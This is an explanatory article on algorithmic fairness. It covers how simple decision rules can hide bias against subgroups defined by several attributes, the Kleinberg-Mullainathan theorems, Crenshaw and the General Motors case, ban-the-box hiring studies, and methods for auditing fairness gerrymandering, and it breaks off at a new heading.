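# Complex predictive models, simple decision rules and hidden bias against subgroups defined by several attributes

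## What are simple rules, complex models and subgroups defined by several attributes?

A decision rule turns facts about a person into a decision, such as whether to grant them a loan or refer them to a hospital. Some rules use two or three facts. Others are statistical models with hundreds of inputs, which engineers fit to past records. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study how such rules treat different groups of people. Many of them now look at subgroups, which are sets of people who share one or more attributes, such as women over 60 on a low income. They want to know whether a simple rule can treat such a subgroup badly without anyone noticing, and whether a complex model would reveal, correct or worsen the problem.

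### One loan, decided twice

Suppose a bank lends only to people who earn at least $40,000 a year and have missed no payment in the past two years. Income and missed payments are the rule's *features*, the facts it uses about an applicant. Two yes-or-no features sort applicants into four boxes, and the bank can look up what percentage of past borrowers in each box failed to repay. Suppose it was 4 per cent for high earners with a clean record, 12 per cent for high earners with a missed payment, 14 per cent for low earners with a clean record, and 25 per cent for low earners with a missed payment. An applicant's *score* is the percentage for their box. The bank then picks a *threshold*, here 10 per cent, and refuses everyone who scores above it. Many systems use 50 per cent, according to the online chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, but a lender that loses far more on a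 default than it earns on a good loan will choose a lower threshold.

This rule is simple because it uses few variables and gives everyone who matches on them the same score. Suppose one applicant is 24 and two months into a first job, and another is 63 and has paid rent on time for twenty years. If both earn $38,000 and have clean records, both score 14 per cent and neither gets a loan.

Now the bank buys a model with 300 features, including time in the current job, rent payments and month-end balances. The output is still an estimated chance of default, and the bank keeps its 10 per cent threshold. But these two applicants can now get different estimates. The model might give the younger one 22 per cent and the older one 5 per cent, so only the older one gets the loan.

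If every possible applicant is plotted as a point on a graph, the *decision boundary* is the line between approval and refusal. The two-variable rule's boundary is a right-angled corner, while the 300-feature model's is a surface in 300 dimensions. How far that surface can bend depends on the model's *capacity*, the range of patterns that a type of model can represent. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) calls the number of variables a model's "width" and names it as a primary source of complexity, but width alone does not give high capacity. Logistic regression, the standard statistical tool for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up one weighted contribution per feature, so its boundary stays flat however many features the bank uses, unless an analyst adds terms for combinations by hand. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees can count a late payment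 heavily for one sort of applicant and hardly at all for another. "Complex model" here means one with the capacity to fit many variables and the ways they combine.

Three hundred features form 44,850 pairs. If each feature is a yes-or-no question, there are about 10^90 boxes, one for each combination of answers, compared with four for two questions. Almost all of those boxes are empty. A bank has no default rate for an empty box, so it has to score an applicant there using data on people who are similar in some respects but not in others.

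### Three measures of a gap between groups

Suppose a cruder score has only two values, 5 per cent and 30 per cent, and the bank refuses every applicant who scores 30 per cent. A thousand applicants live in town and a thousand in the country.

| | Town | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Score 5%: applicants (later defaults) | 800 (40) | 400 (20) |
| Score 30%: applicants (later defaults) | 200 (60) | 600 (180) |
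| Selection rate | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 15.6% | 52.5% |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. In the town, 800 of 1,000 applicants do, so the rate is 80 per cent. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who should not be flagged but are. A "positive" here is a prediction of default, so the town's rate is 140 refusals among the 900 people who would have repaid, or 15.6 per cent. *Calibration* means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the 200 town applicants with a score of 30 per cent, 60 default, which is 30 per cent.

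The score is also perfectly calibrated in the country, where 180 of 600 default, but a country applicant who would have repaid is more than three times as likely to be refused as a town applicant who would have repaid. This happens because country applicants default twice as often overall (20 per cent against 10). When two groups have different default rates, no imperfect score can be calibrated in both and also have equal rates of both kinds of error across them.

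The table also contains figures that a real bank would not have, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. According to a Carnegie Mellon University lecture, the same problem arises with detention before trial, where the false positive rate concerns people who would have committed no crime if a judge had released them.

A *disparity* is a difference between groups in a stated measure. Here it is 40 points in selection rate, about 37 points in false positive rate, and zero in calibration. All three are measurements. Calling any of them unfair takes a further argument about which quantity ought to be equal and why country applicants default more often, and people who agree on every number can still disagree on that. COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States, set off this kind of dispute, which the online chapter *Algorithmic Fairness*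 retells. Northpointe, the company behind the score, defended it on calibration, because among defendants who scored seven, 60 per cent of white and 61 per cent of Black defendants reoffended. ProPublica, a news organisation, attacked it on error rates. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto give the best argument for calibration. If each type of error has a fixed cost, then a single threshold on the true probability gives the lowest total cost, and a single threshold makes sense only if a score means the same thing for everyone. The notes add that people contest the framework itself.

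### When two attributes combine

The groups so far differ in one attribute. When groups differ in two, we can also ask whether the effects of the attributes simply add. Here are made-up approval rates for a loan.

| Effects add up | Under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 50% |
| Women | 50% | 40% |

Women's approval rate is 10 points below men's in both age groups, and the older group's rate is 10 points below the younger group's for both sexes. Older women's rate is 20 points below younger men's, which is the sum of the two gaps, so it could have been calculated from the other three rates.

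| Effects do not add up | Under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 50% |
| Women | 50% | 20% |

The same three figures still predict a rate of 40 per cent for older women, but the actual rate is 20 per cent. The 20-point gap is an *interaction*, the difference between the combined effect of two attributes and the sum of their separate effects.

A model that can only add effects lacks the capacity to reproduce the second table, whatever data it is trained on. If the four groups are equal in size, the closest it can come is 65, 45, 45 and 25 per cent. Each figure is five points off, and the model is too generous to older women and younger men.

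It is easy to mistake effects that add up for an interaction. In the first table, older women do worse than women in general and older people in general, even though nothing interacts. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM GerryMandering* how often audits of language models make this mistake. In their example, a language model scores invented people for anxiety and depression. Its anxiety score rises by three points if the person is female, and its depression score rises by four if the person is Muslim. A Muslim woman therefore ends up five points from the starting profile (the long side of a 3-4-5 triangle), farther than either attribute alone would put her, even though the two effects only add. The team built 150 artificial datasets with no interactions and tested 738 subgroups in each. The usual criterion, which flags a combination when it fares worse than each of its parts,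 produced an average of 66 false alarms per dataset, compared with 0.09 when each combination was compared with the sum of its parts.

Whether attributes interact depends on the scale used. In the first table, the effects add when measured in percentage points. Measured as ratios, each attribute multiplies a person's chances by five-sixths, which predicts 41.7 per cent for older women instead of the actual 40. The absence of an interaction also doesn't justify a gap, and older women in the first table are still 20 points behind younger men. An interaction describes how a gap arises, not how large or how wrong it is.

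### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

Concern about combined attributes is older than machine learning and comes largely from American employment law and the work of the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), she argued that courts considered only one axis of discrimination at a time. They based their understanding of race discrimination on the experience of Black men and their understanding of sex discrimination on that of white women, and so overlooked Black women.

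Crenshaw's first example was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Division* (1976), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. Five Black women had sued the company over its seniority-based layoffs, in which the most recently hired workers lost their jobs first. This simple rule used only one variable, the date of hire. But according to the trial evidence that Crenshaw reports, General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job in the layoffs.

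The court considered sex and race discrimination separately. It found no sex discrimination that the seniority system could have carried forward, because the company had employed women for years before 1964. Crenshaw points out that these women were white. The court dismissed the race claim and suggested joining it to another race case against the same company. The plaintiffs replied that theirs was not purely a race case. The court would hear a claim of race discrimination, or sex discrimination, "or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". It feared that allowing combined claims would create endless new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

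This looks harsh as law, but the number of subgroups does grow as quickly as feared. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 subgroups if each attribute can be yes, no or left open, with at least one specified. Computer scientists face the same rapid growth when they search for a gap that no single attribute reveals, a pattern they call fairness gerrymandering.

In 1977 the Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the layoff claim for a different reason: a new Supreme Court ruling protected neutral seniority systems even when they perpetuated earlier discrimination. The Fifth Circuit, however, recognized combined claims in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). The employer had given a Black man the post that a Black woman wanted, and women held 16 of its 36 supervisory positions. The trial court had relied on both facts, but the appeals judges held that neither could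 rebut a claim of discrimination against Black women, because an employer can discriminate against them while treating Black men and white women properly.

Crenshaw wrote that Black women sometimes suffer the combined effects of practices that discriminate by race and practices that discriminate by sex. At other times they suffer discrimination as Black women, "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". The tables above show a similar distinction, but the match is loose because she was writing about people's lives and the law's categories, and Rahul and colleagues describe their own additive test as a working definition rather than the theory's definition.

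She also saw that a plaintiff who can use only the figures for her own subgroup may have too few cases to prove a disparity. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a court would not let a Black woman rely on figures for all women or for all Black employees. Black women held between 0 and 2.2 per cent of first-level supervisory jobs in the years at issue, compared with 70 per cent or more for white men. But promoting just two Black women would have brought the figure up to the expected level, and the court declined to find a disparity based on so small a number.

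### Three claims to keep apart

Many people who work on these systems assume that a simple model is easier to check for bias. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this a common theme of research on interpretable models, those whose workings a person can follow. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, likewise states that possible biases are easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model than in a black box. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023) describes a stronger version of the assumption in medicine, that an explainable model necessarily reduces bias or at least exposes it. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports a consensus that explanations matter for fairness, but also cites numerous critics who find that many explanation methods lack what is needed to detect bias.

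The presumption is partly right. Anyone can read the bank's two-variable rule, confirm that it mentions neither sex nor age, and argue about the $40,000. Reading it will not show that the 14 per cent box holds both a 22 per cent risk and a 5 per cent risk, or which subgroups the low-risk people in that box belong to. For that, someone needs more variables. From here it is a short step to thinking that complex models are the fairer choice, and the step runs together three claims:

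1. Simple rules hide differences between people, and so between subgroups.
2. Complex models make those differences measurable.
3. Deciding by a complex model makes outcomes fairer.

The claim about hiding concerns information. It is close to true by definition for any rule that pools unlike people, but it takes evidence to show whether the hidden differences correspond to subgroups anyone should worry about. The claim about measurement concerns auditing. It can hold even if the bank never uses the complex model to decide on loans. The bank could keep its two-variable rule and run the 300-feature model on the same applicants just to see whom the rule turns away. But the claim can fail if the bank has no record of its applicants' sex or age, or if too few of them are older women to measure anything.

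The claim about outcomes needs the most evidence. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, under their assumptions, some more complex rule is always both more accurate and more equitable than a simple one, but a bank that trains a model on its own records won't necessarily find that rule. The records may reflect past discrimination, and the 5 per cent score for the 63-year-old may be based on only a few people like her. Testing the claim requires running both rules on the same applicants and comparing selection rates, error rates and calibration for older women in particular, since accuracy could improve across all applicants without any benefit to them.

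## How can a simple decision rule hide unfair treatment?

The bank's two-variable rule gave the same score to an applicant with a 22 per cent risk and one with a 5 per cent risk. Kleinberg and Mullainathan modelled this loss of detail mathematically. They proved that for any simple rule, some more complex rule is both more accurate and more equitable, and that simplifying gives a decision-maker a reason to discriminate against a disadvantaged group.

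### A college that ignores essays

Their example is a college that stops reading admission essays. Suppose it has 200 applicants, 100 from an advantaged group A and 100 from a disadvantaged group D. Group A submits 60 strong essays and 40 weak ones. Group D, whose schools have less money, submits 30 strong and 70 weak. Suppose also that in both groups, 80 per cent of applicants with strong essays would finish the degree, compared with 40 per cent of those with weak essays. If the college ignores the essays and knows nothing else, it gives every applicant the same score of 58 per cent, the average chance of finishing.

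That score is 22 points too low for the 30 strong writers in group D. An auditor who compared scores with outcomes by group would find that 64 per cent of A and 52 per cent of D finish the degree, against a prediction of 58 per cent for both. This comparison would show that the college overrates group D on average, but it would not reveal that the college underrates the strong writers in D, because the auditor cannot identify them without the essays.

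The 60 strong writers in A suffer the same 22-point error, so the scores alone don't single out D for worse treatment. Kleinberg and Mullainathan object that the college could admit more applicants from D and better students overall.

### The model

Each applicant has a *feature vector* x, a list of yes-or-no answers, and belongs to group A or group D. The true value f(x) measures what the college wants in a student, here the chance of finishing the degree. It depends only on the features, so two applicants with the same features have the same value even if they belong to different groups.

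Group D's disadvantage is that fewer of its members have the features that go with high values. Write μ(x, A) for the fraction of all applicants who have features x and belong to A, and μ(x, D) for the same fraction in D. The *disadvantage condition* is that, whenever f(x) > f(x′),

$$\frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x,D)} > \frac{\mu(x',A)}{\mu(x',D)}.$$

In the example, the ratio of A to D is 60 to 30, or 2, among strong writers and 40 to 70, or about 0.57, among weak writers. With more features, f has more levels, and the ratio has to rise from each level to the next.

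A rule sorts applicants into *cells* and scores each cell by its average f. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a rule simple if every cell fixes the values of some variables and leaves the others open, and at least one cell contains people with different values of f. Group membership counts as a variable. The bank's two-variable rule fits this definition, as does any decision tree that splits applicants on one yes-or-no variable at a time and stops before it has separated everyone.

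The college ranks the cells by score and admits from the top until it has filled its places, drawing lots within the last cell if it can't take everyone there. *Efficiency* is the average f of the people it admits, and *equity* is the share of them who belong to D. One rule *strictly improves* on another if it does at least as well on both measures at every admission rate, and better on both at some rate.

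### Every simple rule has a better alternative

The first theorem is that, for every simple rule, some other rule strictly improves on it. In the example, the college could rank D's 30 strong writers first and pool the other 170 applicants, whose average is 0.54. It would fill its 100 places with those 30 writers and 70 applicants drawn from the pool, about 29 of them from D. Efficiency would rise from 0.58 to 0.62 and D's share from 50 to 59 per cent.

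The proof generalises this move. It starts with a cell that includes members of both groups and people with different true values. The feature vector with the highest true value in that cell occurs in both groups, so some members of D have it. The proof moves a small fraction of these members of D into a new cell, which ranks higher because their true value is above the old cell's average. Both measures therefore rise at some admission rates and fall at none. The fraction has to be small so that the old cell keeps its place in the ranking after losing some of its best members.

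This leaves rules in which every mixed cell contains only one group. For these rules, Kleinberg and Mullainathan needed the lemma that, for at least one feature vector, the rule gives members of A a higher score than members of D with identical features. If the true value is at or above A's score, the rule underrates those members of D, and moving a few of them up improves both measures. If the true value is at or below D's score, the rule overrates those members of A, and moving a few of them down also improves both measures. If the true value lies between the two scores, a few people from each group go into a new cell together.

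### A reason to discriminate

The second theorem concerns rules that ignore group membership. If such a rule has at least one cell that mixes different true values, splitting every cell by group raises efficiency at some admission rates and never lowers it. The split also reduces equity at some admission rates and never improves it.

In the essay example, the split produces averages of 0.64 for group A and 0.52 for group D. A college that cares only about completion rates would fill its 100 places with everyone in group A and admit nobody from D. If it read the essays, it would have no reason to exclude group D, because strong writers in both groups finish at the same rate.

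The proof starts from the disadvantage condition, which implies that in any cell that mixes true values, A's members are more concentrated among the higher values than D's. A's average therefore exceeds D's, so splitting the cell by group moves A's members up the ranking and D's members down. When a cell contains just one feature vector, the two groups have equal averages and the split changes nothing.

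A simple rule can even use group membership in place of a variable that matters. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe applicants who are qualified if they have at least two of three skills. Suppose each member of group A has each skill with a probability of 90 per cent, each member of group D with a probability of 10 per cent, and the groups are equal in size. An employer who wants to hire half the applicants and can check only one fact about each does best to check their group. Hiring all of A produces a workforce that is 97 per cent qualified, compared with 91 per cent from hiring everyone who has the first skill. The employer therefore rejects every qualified member of D, although qualification depends only on skills.

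Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this result with the psychology of stereotypes. People think in categories that fix a few features and leave the rest open (a "red car" can be any age or size), and stereotyping means treating distinguishable individuals alike because they share a category. On this view, someone who demands a simple algorithm is asking for stereotypes built from data. The stereotypes in the model are accurate because every score is the true average of its cell, but real stereotypes are often inaccurate.

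### The most accurate rule can be less equitable

It would be easy to read the first theorem as proof that the college should simply rank everyone by true value. Here are four ways to fill the 100 places:

| Rule | Efficiency | D's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and draw lots | 0.58 | 50% |
| Ignore essays and admit group A first | 0.64 | 0% |
| Admit D's strong writers first, then draw lots | 0.62 | 59% |
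| Admit all strong writers first, then draw lots | 0.76 | 36% |

The last rule is by far the most accurate, but it gives D fewer places than ignoring essays does. If the college had only 90 places and gave them all to the strong writers, D would get a third of them, compared with half under the pooled rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar example and acknowledge that it fits the intuition that simpler rules are fairer. They call the intuition misleading because a third rule still beats the simple one on both measures. But that third rule is not the most accurate one, so a college that switches from the simple rule to the most accurate one can still leave D with fewer places.

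*A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) still uses this intuition. It pairs a model that has all the features with a deliberately simple one, fitted on the smallest set of non-sensitive features that passes a fairness test. In the essay example, a designer who cared about D's share and could choose only between the first and last rules would be right to prefer the simple one.

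The rule that beats the simple one also depends on group membership. No rule in this example that ignores group membership improves both efficiency and D's share. If the college must treat all strong writers alike and all weak writers alike, it can only choose how many places go to each kind. A third of the strong writers belong to D, compared with 64 per cent of the weak ones, so every place it moves from weak to strong writers raises efficiency and lowers D's share.

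The law may forbid the college or employer to use group membership at all. Agan and Starr (2016) explain in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars American employers from treating applicants differently by race or sex, even when the statistical generalisation behind the treatment is accurate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that A and D need not be legally protected groups and could be regions or kinds of school, which admissions offices often take into account. They add that lawmakers need to know what would be lost by banning a variable before they can judge whether to ban it.

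### Testing the assumptions

Everyone in the model knows f, but a real college, like the bank, has to estimate it from imperfect records. Even if the college knew f exactly, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof sets no minimum size for the gain, because it moves only a very small share of applicants. The gain also need not occur at the admission rate the college uses. If the college already admits everyone in a cell, reordering the people inside it doesn't change who is admitted.

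The model also assumes that the same features imply the same prospects in both groups. Test scores probably violate this assumption. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, cite evidence that SAT scores predict college grades better for high-income students than for low-income ones, and they note that access to test preparation can raise richer students' scores at every level of ability. If so, a high-income and a low-income applicant with the same score have different prospects, f depends on group, and a decision-maker who wants accuracy has a reason to use group membership even when every available feature is known.

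Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that the disadvantage condition cannot be weakened to require only that A have the higher average value. Their counterexample has two features, and the average value is 0.182 in A and 0.174 in D. Yet D has the higher average both among people with the first feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among people without it (0.050 against 0.047). A has the higher overall average only because more of its members have the first feature, 20 per cent against 16. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. In this population, if a decision-maker who knows only the first feature also takes group membership into account, both efficiency and D's share rise, and no rule strictly improves on the resulting simple rule. However, it is debatable whether D is the disadvantaged group, because it supplies 60 per cent of the applicants with both features, who have the highest value.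 Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open how far the condition could be weakened.

Measuring equity as a share of places is the most contestable choice. The rule with the best equity score puts D's strong writers first. All 30 of them get in, while a strong writer in A has a 41 per cent chance, the same as a weak writer in either group. Suppose we instead measure how often the college rejects strong writers. This rule rejects 59 per cent of them in A and none in D. Ignoring essays and drawing lots for the 100 places rejects half in each group. Admitting all strong writers, which is the most accurate rule, rejects none in either group, so it is also the fairest on this measure.

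Liang and colleagues define fairness as a small gap between two groups' average errors. In their model, a regulator controls which inputs an algorithm may use, and a company or college then maximises accuracy with those inputs. The regulator can ban an input or blur it, for instance by reporting test scores only in broad bands. They proved that if the algorithm may use group identity, banning any other input that would affect decisions leaves every regulator worse off, however much that regulator values fairness. If the algorithm may not use group identity, some regulators do best by banning test scores altogether.

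This supports Kleinberg and Mullainathan's case against discarding information, but only where decision-makers are allowed to use group membership. American colleges are mostly not allowed to use race in admissions, because the Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 2023, after Liang and colleagues posted their paper.

Finally, the theorems cover only one kind of simplicity, in which a rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing the values of some attributes. A logistic regression on five variables can give almost everyone a different score, so it has no cells to average over. Kleinberg and Mullainathan list such models as an open problem. The "more complex" rule in their theorem also need not resemble a 300-feature model. "Admit D's strong writers, then draw lots" is a short rule, and it counts as complex only because its second cell combines three kinds of applicant that no single set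 of fixed values describes.

In practice, high capacity gives a wider choice of models. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) examines Rashomon sets, collections of models that perform almost as well as the best one. It compares scoring systems, which add up whole-number points, with more complex decision diagrams, in which every branching point is itself a small linear model. The near-best diagrams spanned a wider range of gaps in selection rate between men and women than the near-best scoring systems, with some diagrams favouring men and others favouring women. An engineer who picks a diagram on accuracy alone could end up at either end of that range.

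### Ban the box

Kleinberg and Mullainathan point to a hiring experiment as a real-world analogue. Many American employers ask applicants to tick a box if they have a criminal conviction. "Ban-the-box" laws remove the question from the application form, though employers may still check records later. Supporters expected the laws to help Black men in particular, since about 25 per cent of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6 per cent of other Americans, according to an estimate that Agan and Starr quote. In the model's terms, the laws remove a feature correlated with group but leave the group visible, because an applicant's name often suggests his race.

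Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place's law took effect in 2015. The jobs were entry-level ones, mostly in restaurants and shops. Applications went out in pairs, one under a distinctively Black name and one under a distinctively white name, and Agan and Starr varied at random whether an applicant had a felony conviction. They then counted callbacks, meaning personal and positive replies. Autor (2025), in *Crime, policy, and prejudice*, a set of lecture slides, reprints the results for companies that had the box and removed it:

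| Callback rate | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no conviction | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| Black, conviction | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| White, no conviction | 14.1% | 14.8% |
| White, conviction | 8.7% | 14.8% |

White applicants received 7 per cent more callbacks than Black applicants before the laws and 43 per cent more afterwards. White men with convictions gained most, and Black men without convictions lost. Agan and Starr could not randomise which companies had a box, so they also tracked companies that had never used one, where the racial gap barely changed. Subtracting that change leaves an increase in the gap of about 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. This estimate is suggestive but imprecise.

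The racial gap in callbacks widened, as the second theorem predicts, but by more than seems likely if employers only wanted accuracy. Before the laws, a conviction lowered an applicant's callback rate by about 5.4 percentage points, whether he was Black or white. The quoted conviction rates differ by 19 percentage points, so an employer who used them in place of the missing answer would have widened the gap by about one point (19 per cent of 5.4). The raw gap at these companies widened by nearly four points, which a desire for accuracy would explain only if conviction rates differed by about 70 percentage points.

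Agan and Starr also varied whether applicants had a high school diploma or a GED, an equivalency certificate. A GED predicts a conviction much more strongly than race does, and employers may lawfully consider it, but they gave it no more weight after the laws than before. According to *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, the best interpretation is that employers exaggerated racial differences in conviction rates, which would make their stereotypes false as well as coarse, whereas the model's are only coarse.

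Removing the felony-record box from job applications doesn't have to backfire. In Autor's model, an employer can hire from a group in which some people have felony records or from a second group in which nobody does. Suppose a worker from the first group is worth 10 to the firm without a record and 2 with one, while a worker from the second group is worth 6. Checking an applicant costs 1 with the box and 1.5 without it. If 20 per cent of the first group have records, the firm uses the box until the law removes it, then stops checking and hires from the whole group, as the law's supporters hope. At 40 per cent, it pays for the more expensive checks and hires the same people as before. At 70 per cent, the checks cost too much and hiring without them is too risky, so the firm hires only from the second group. This hurts people in the first group without records, since the firm was already rejecting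 those with records.

Supporters of the laws dispute who is to blame for the wider gap. In a fact sheet that Autor reprints, the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, attributes it to unlawful discrimination by employers who stereotype Black men as criminals. Zatz, in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences Part III*, makes the same objection and adds that critics of the laws use the wrong conception of racial equality and ignore cumulative harms. These are good arguments about responsibility, but they don't refute the callback figures. A regulator who removes a variable still has to expect some decision-makers to replace it with a worse one, lawfully or not.

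Similar substitutions may occur elsewhere. Econofact reports research finding that bans on credit checks reduced Black job-seekers' rate of finding work by 7 to 16 per cent, while allowing employers to drug-test workers raised the employment of low-skilled Black men by 7 to 30 per cent. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, suggest that employers who lose access to criminal histories may rely more on other criteria that correlate with a criminal record.

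The effect of ban-the-box laws on who has a job is much less certain. Doleac and Hansen (2016), in *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, estimated that the laws cut employment among young, low-skilled Black men by 3.4 percentage points. The effect depended on several attributes at once. According to a summary by Kreuze that PBS published, employment rose for older low-skilled Black men and for highly educated Black women.

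Later work has weakened the finding. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded the laws. The estimate held up in the survey behind Doleac and Hansen's main result, but a second, much larger survey showed no clear effect. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the data to 2019, when many more laws covered private employers, and found no consistent effect on the employment of less-educated men of any race. They suspect that the laws change little because many employers were already willing to hire people with criminal histories and the laws are difficult to enforce. In one survey they cite, 21 per cent of businesses around Minneapolis and St. Paul were still illegally asking about criminal history on their application forms in 2016.

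## Why do checks on one attribute at a time miss some groups, and how are those groups found?

Before their hiring experiment began, Agan and Starr knew they would compare Black and white applicants. An auditor who doesn't know which group a rule harms usually checks one attribute at a time, first race, then sex, then age. A rule can pass all of these checks and still reject everyone in a large subgroup.

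### Accepting only Black men and white women

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two attributes, race and gender. Half the population is Black and half is white, and half of each race are women. A classifier (a model that sorts people into two classes) accepts Black men and white women and rejects everyone else.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both |
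|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares acceptance rates by race or by sex finds 50 per cent for every group. If half of each subgroup deserves acceptance, comparing error rates doesn't reveal the disparity either, because the classifier wrongly accepts half of the undeserving people of each race and each sex. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern *fairness gerrymandering* and note that it can arise by accident or by design. The whole disparity comes from the interaction between race and sex, since neither alone changes the acceptance rate.

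### How many groups, and how bad is each one?

The obvious remedy is to check combinations of attributes too. A subgroup can be defined by setting each yes-or-no attribute to yes or no, or leaving it open, so six such attributes give 3^6 − 1 = 728 subgroups besides the whole population. A computer can check these quickly, but each additional yes-or-no attribute roughly triples the number, and attributes with more than two values increase it faster. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) counted 56,008,799 subgroups in a set of US census records with 12 protected attributes.

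An auditor can't demand equal treatment for every possible set of people. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier by definition treats one such set badly, the people it gets wrong. The auditor therefore has to choose a family of groups before looking at the errors. One natural family is the *conjunctions*, such as "female and over 60 and on a low income". A larger one is the *linear groups*, or halfspaces. Each linear group assigns a weight to every protected attribute and includes the people whose weighted total passes a cut-off. Every conjunction of yes-or-no attributes is also a linear group, but many linear groups have no short description in words.

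For each group g in the chosen family, let α(g) be its share of the population and β(g) the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. Kearns and colleagues call a classifier γ-fair if

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ in the family.}$$

In the example, each of the four subgroups is a quarter of the population with a gap of 50 points, so its score is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. There is also a version for false positive rates, in which α(g) counts only the group's members who should not be flagged and β(g) is the gap in false positive rates. (Other researchers independently proposed a similar demand for calibration, called multicalibration.)

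Multiplying size by gap gives less weight to harm in small groups. A 50-point gap in 1 per cent of the population scores 0.005, the same as a 1-point gap in half the population. With γ set at 0.01, a classifier could have either gap and pass. Kearns and colleagues justify this weighting on statistical grounds, because no dataset of ordinary size gives a precise rate for a tiny group. That is a good reason to be cautious about the small group's figure, but not to think that a 50-point gap matters less to the people in it. An auditor would do better to report size and gap separately. Němeček and colleagues, who use the same measure, concede that neglecting small groups makes it inadequate for correcting intersectional bias, though they still see value in checking every group that has enough data.

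### Finding a group is a prediction task

When there are millions of groups, or infinitely many in the case of linear groups, an auditor needs a better method than checking each one in turn. Kearns and colleagues proved that the auditor can instead train a model to predict the classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone. The auditor doesn't need to see the classifier's other inputs or know that they exist.

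To see why this works, suppose the classifier accepts half of all applicants, but a group that makes up a share α of them has an acceptance rate β below one half. The overall rate is still one half, so everyone else's rate must be above it by αβ/(1 − α). Now the auditor guesses "rejected" for each member of the group and "accepted" for each non-member. The guess is right for ½ + β of the members and for ½ + αβ/(1 − α) of the others. Weighting the two by size gives an accuracy of

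$$\alpha\left(\tfrac12+\beta\right)+(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12+\frac{\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha}\right)=\tfrac12+2\alpha\beta.$$

The guess's accuracy is therefore exactly ½ plus twice the group's unfairness score. For Black women in the example, that is ½ + 2 × 0.125, or 75 per cent. Conversely, any yes-or-no rule that predicts the decisions from protected attributes with better than 50 per cent accuracy splits the population into two groups with different acceptance rates. The most accurate rule in the family identifies the group with the highest score.

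Computer scientists call this kind of prediction *weak agnostic learning*. It is "agnostic" because nobody assumes that any rule in the family predicts the decisions perfectly, and "weak" because the learning algorithm only has to beat a coin toss by some margin whenever a rule in the family can do so. Kearns and colleagues proved that an algorithm for auditing can be turned into one for weak agnostic learning, and vice versa, with small losses in precision. To audit false positive rates, the auditor trains the model only on people who should not have been flagged.

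Němeček and colleagues proved that, at any acceptance rate, the group with the highest score is the one whose share of the accepted people differs most from its share of the rejected people. In the example, Black women make up none of the accepted people and half of the rejected people.

The bank could audit its two-variable rule this way by training a large model to predict approvals from age, sex and region. If the model predicts them well, some combination of those attributes is associated with approval or refusal. The model must be able to fit combinations of attributes, though. In the Kearns example, a linear regression on race and sex gives both attributes a weight of zero and so doesn't detect the bias.

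### What the hardness result rules out

Because the two problems are equivalent, auditing is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which is very hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can audit conjunctions or linear groups on every possible population in polynomial time. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

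An auditor can still check 728 groups one by one, and an audit of a particular bank's records may still succeed. Logistic regression, neural networks and other standard methods often learn accurate models for problems that are intractable in the worst case. The equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each population separately, so a method that can learn to predict the decisions in a given dataset can also be used to audit them.

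*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) showed that the difficulty extends beyond contrived populations. Even when the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), it is hard to distinguish a classifier that treats all linear groups evenly from one that is slightly unfair to one of them. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extended this result to linear groups whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, so that every candidate group contains half the population. Both proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions. According to the 2026 paper, most progress on auditing has been for families with few enough groups to list.

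An audit that finds a mistreated group is more conclusive than one that finds none. Anyone can confirm the mistreatment by counting, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a group that exists.

### The Learner and the Auditor

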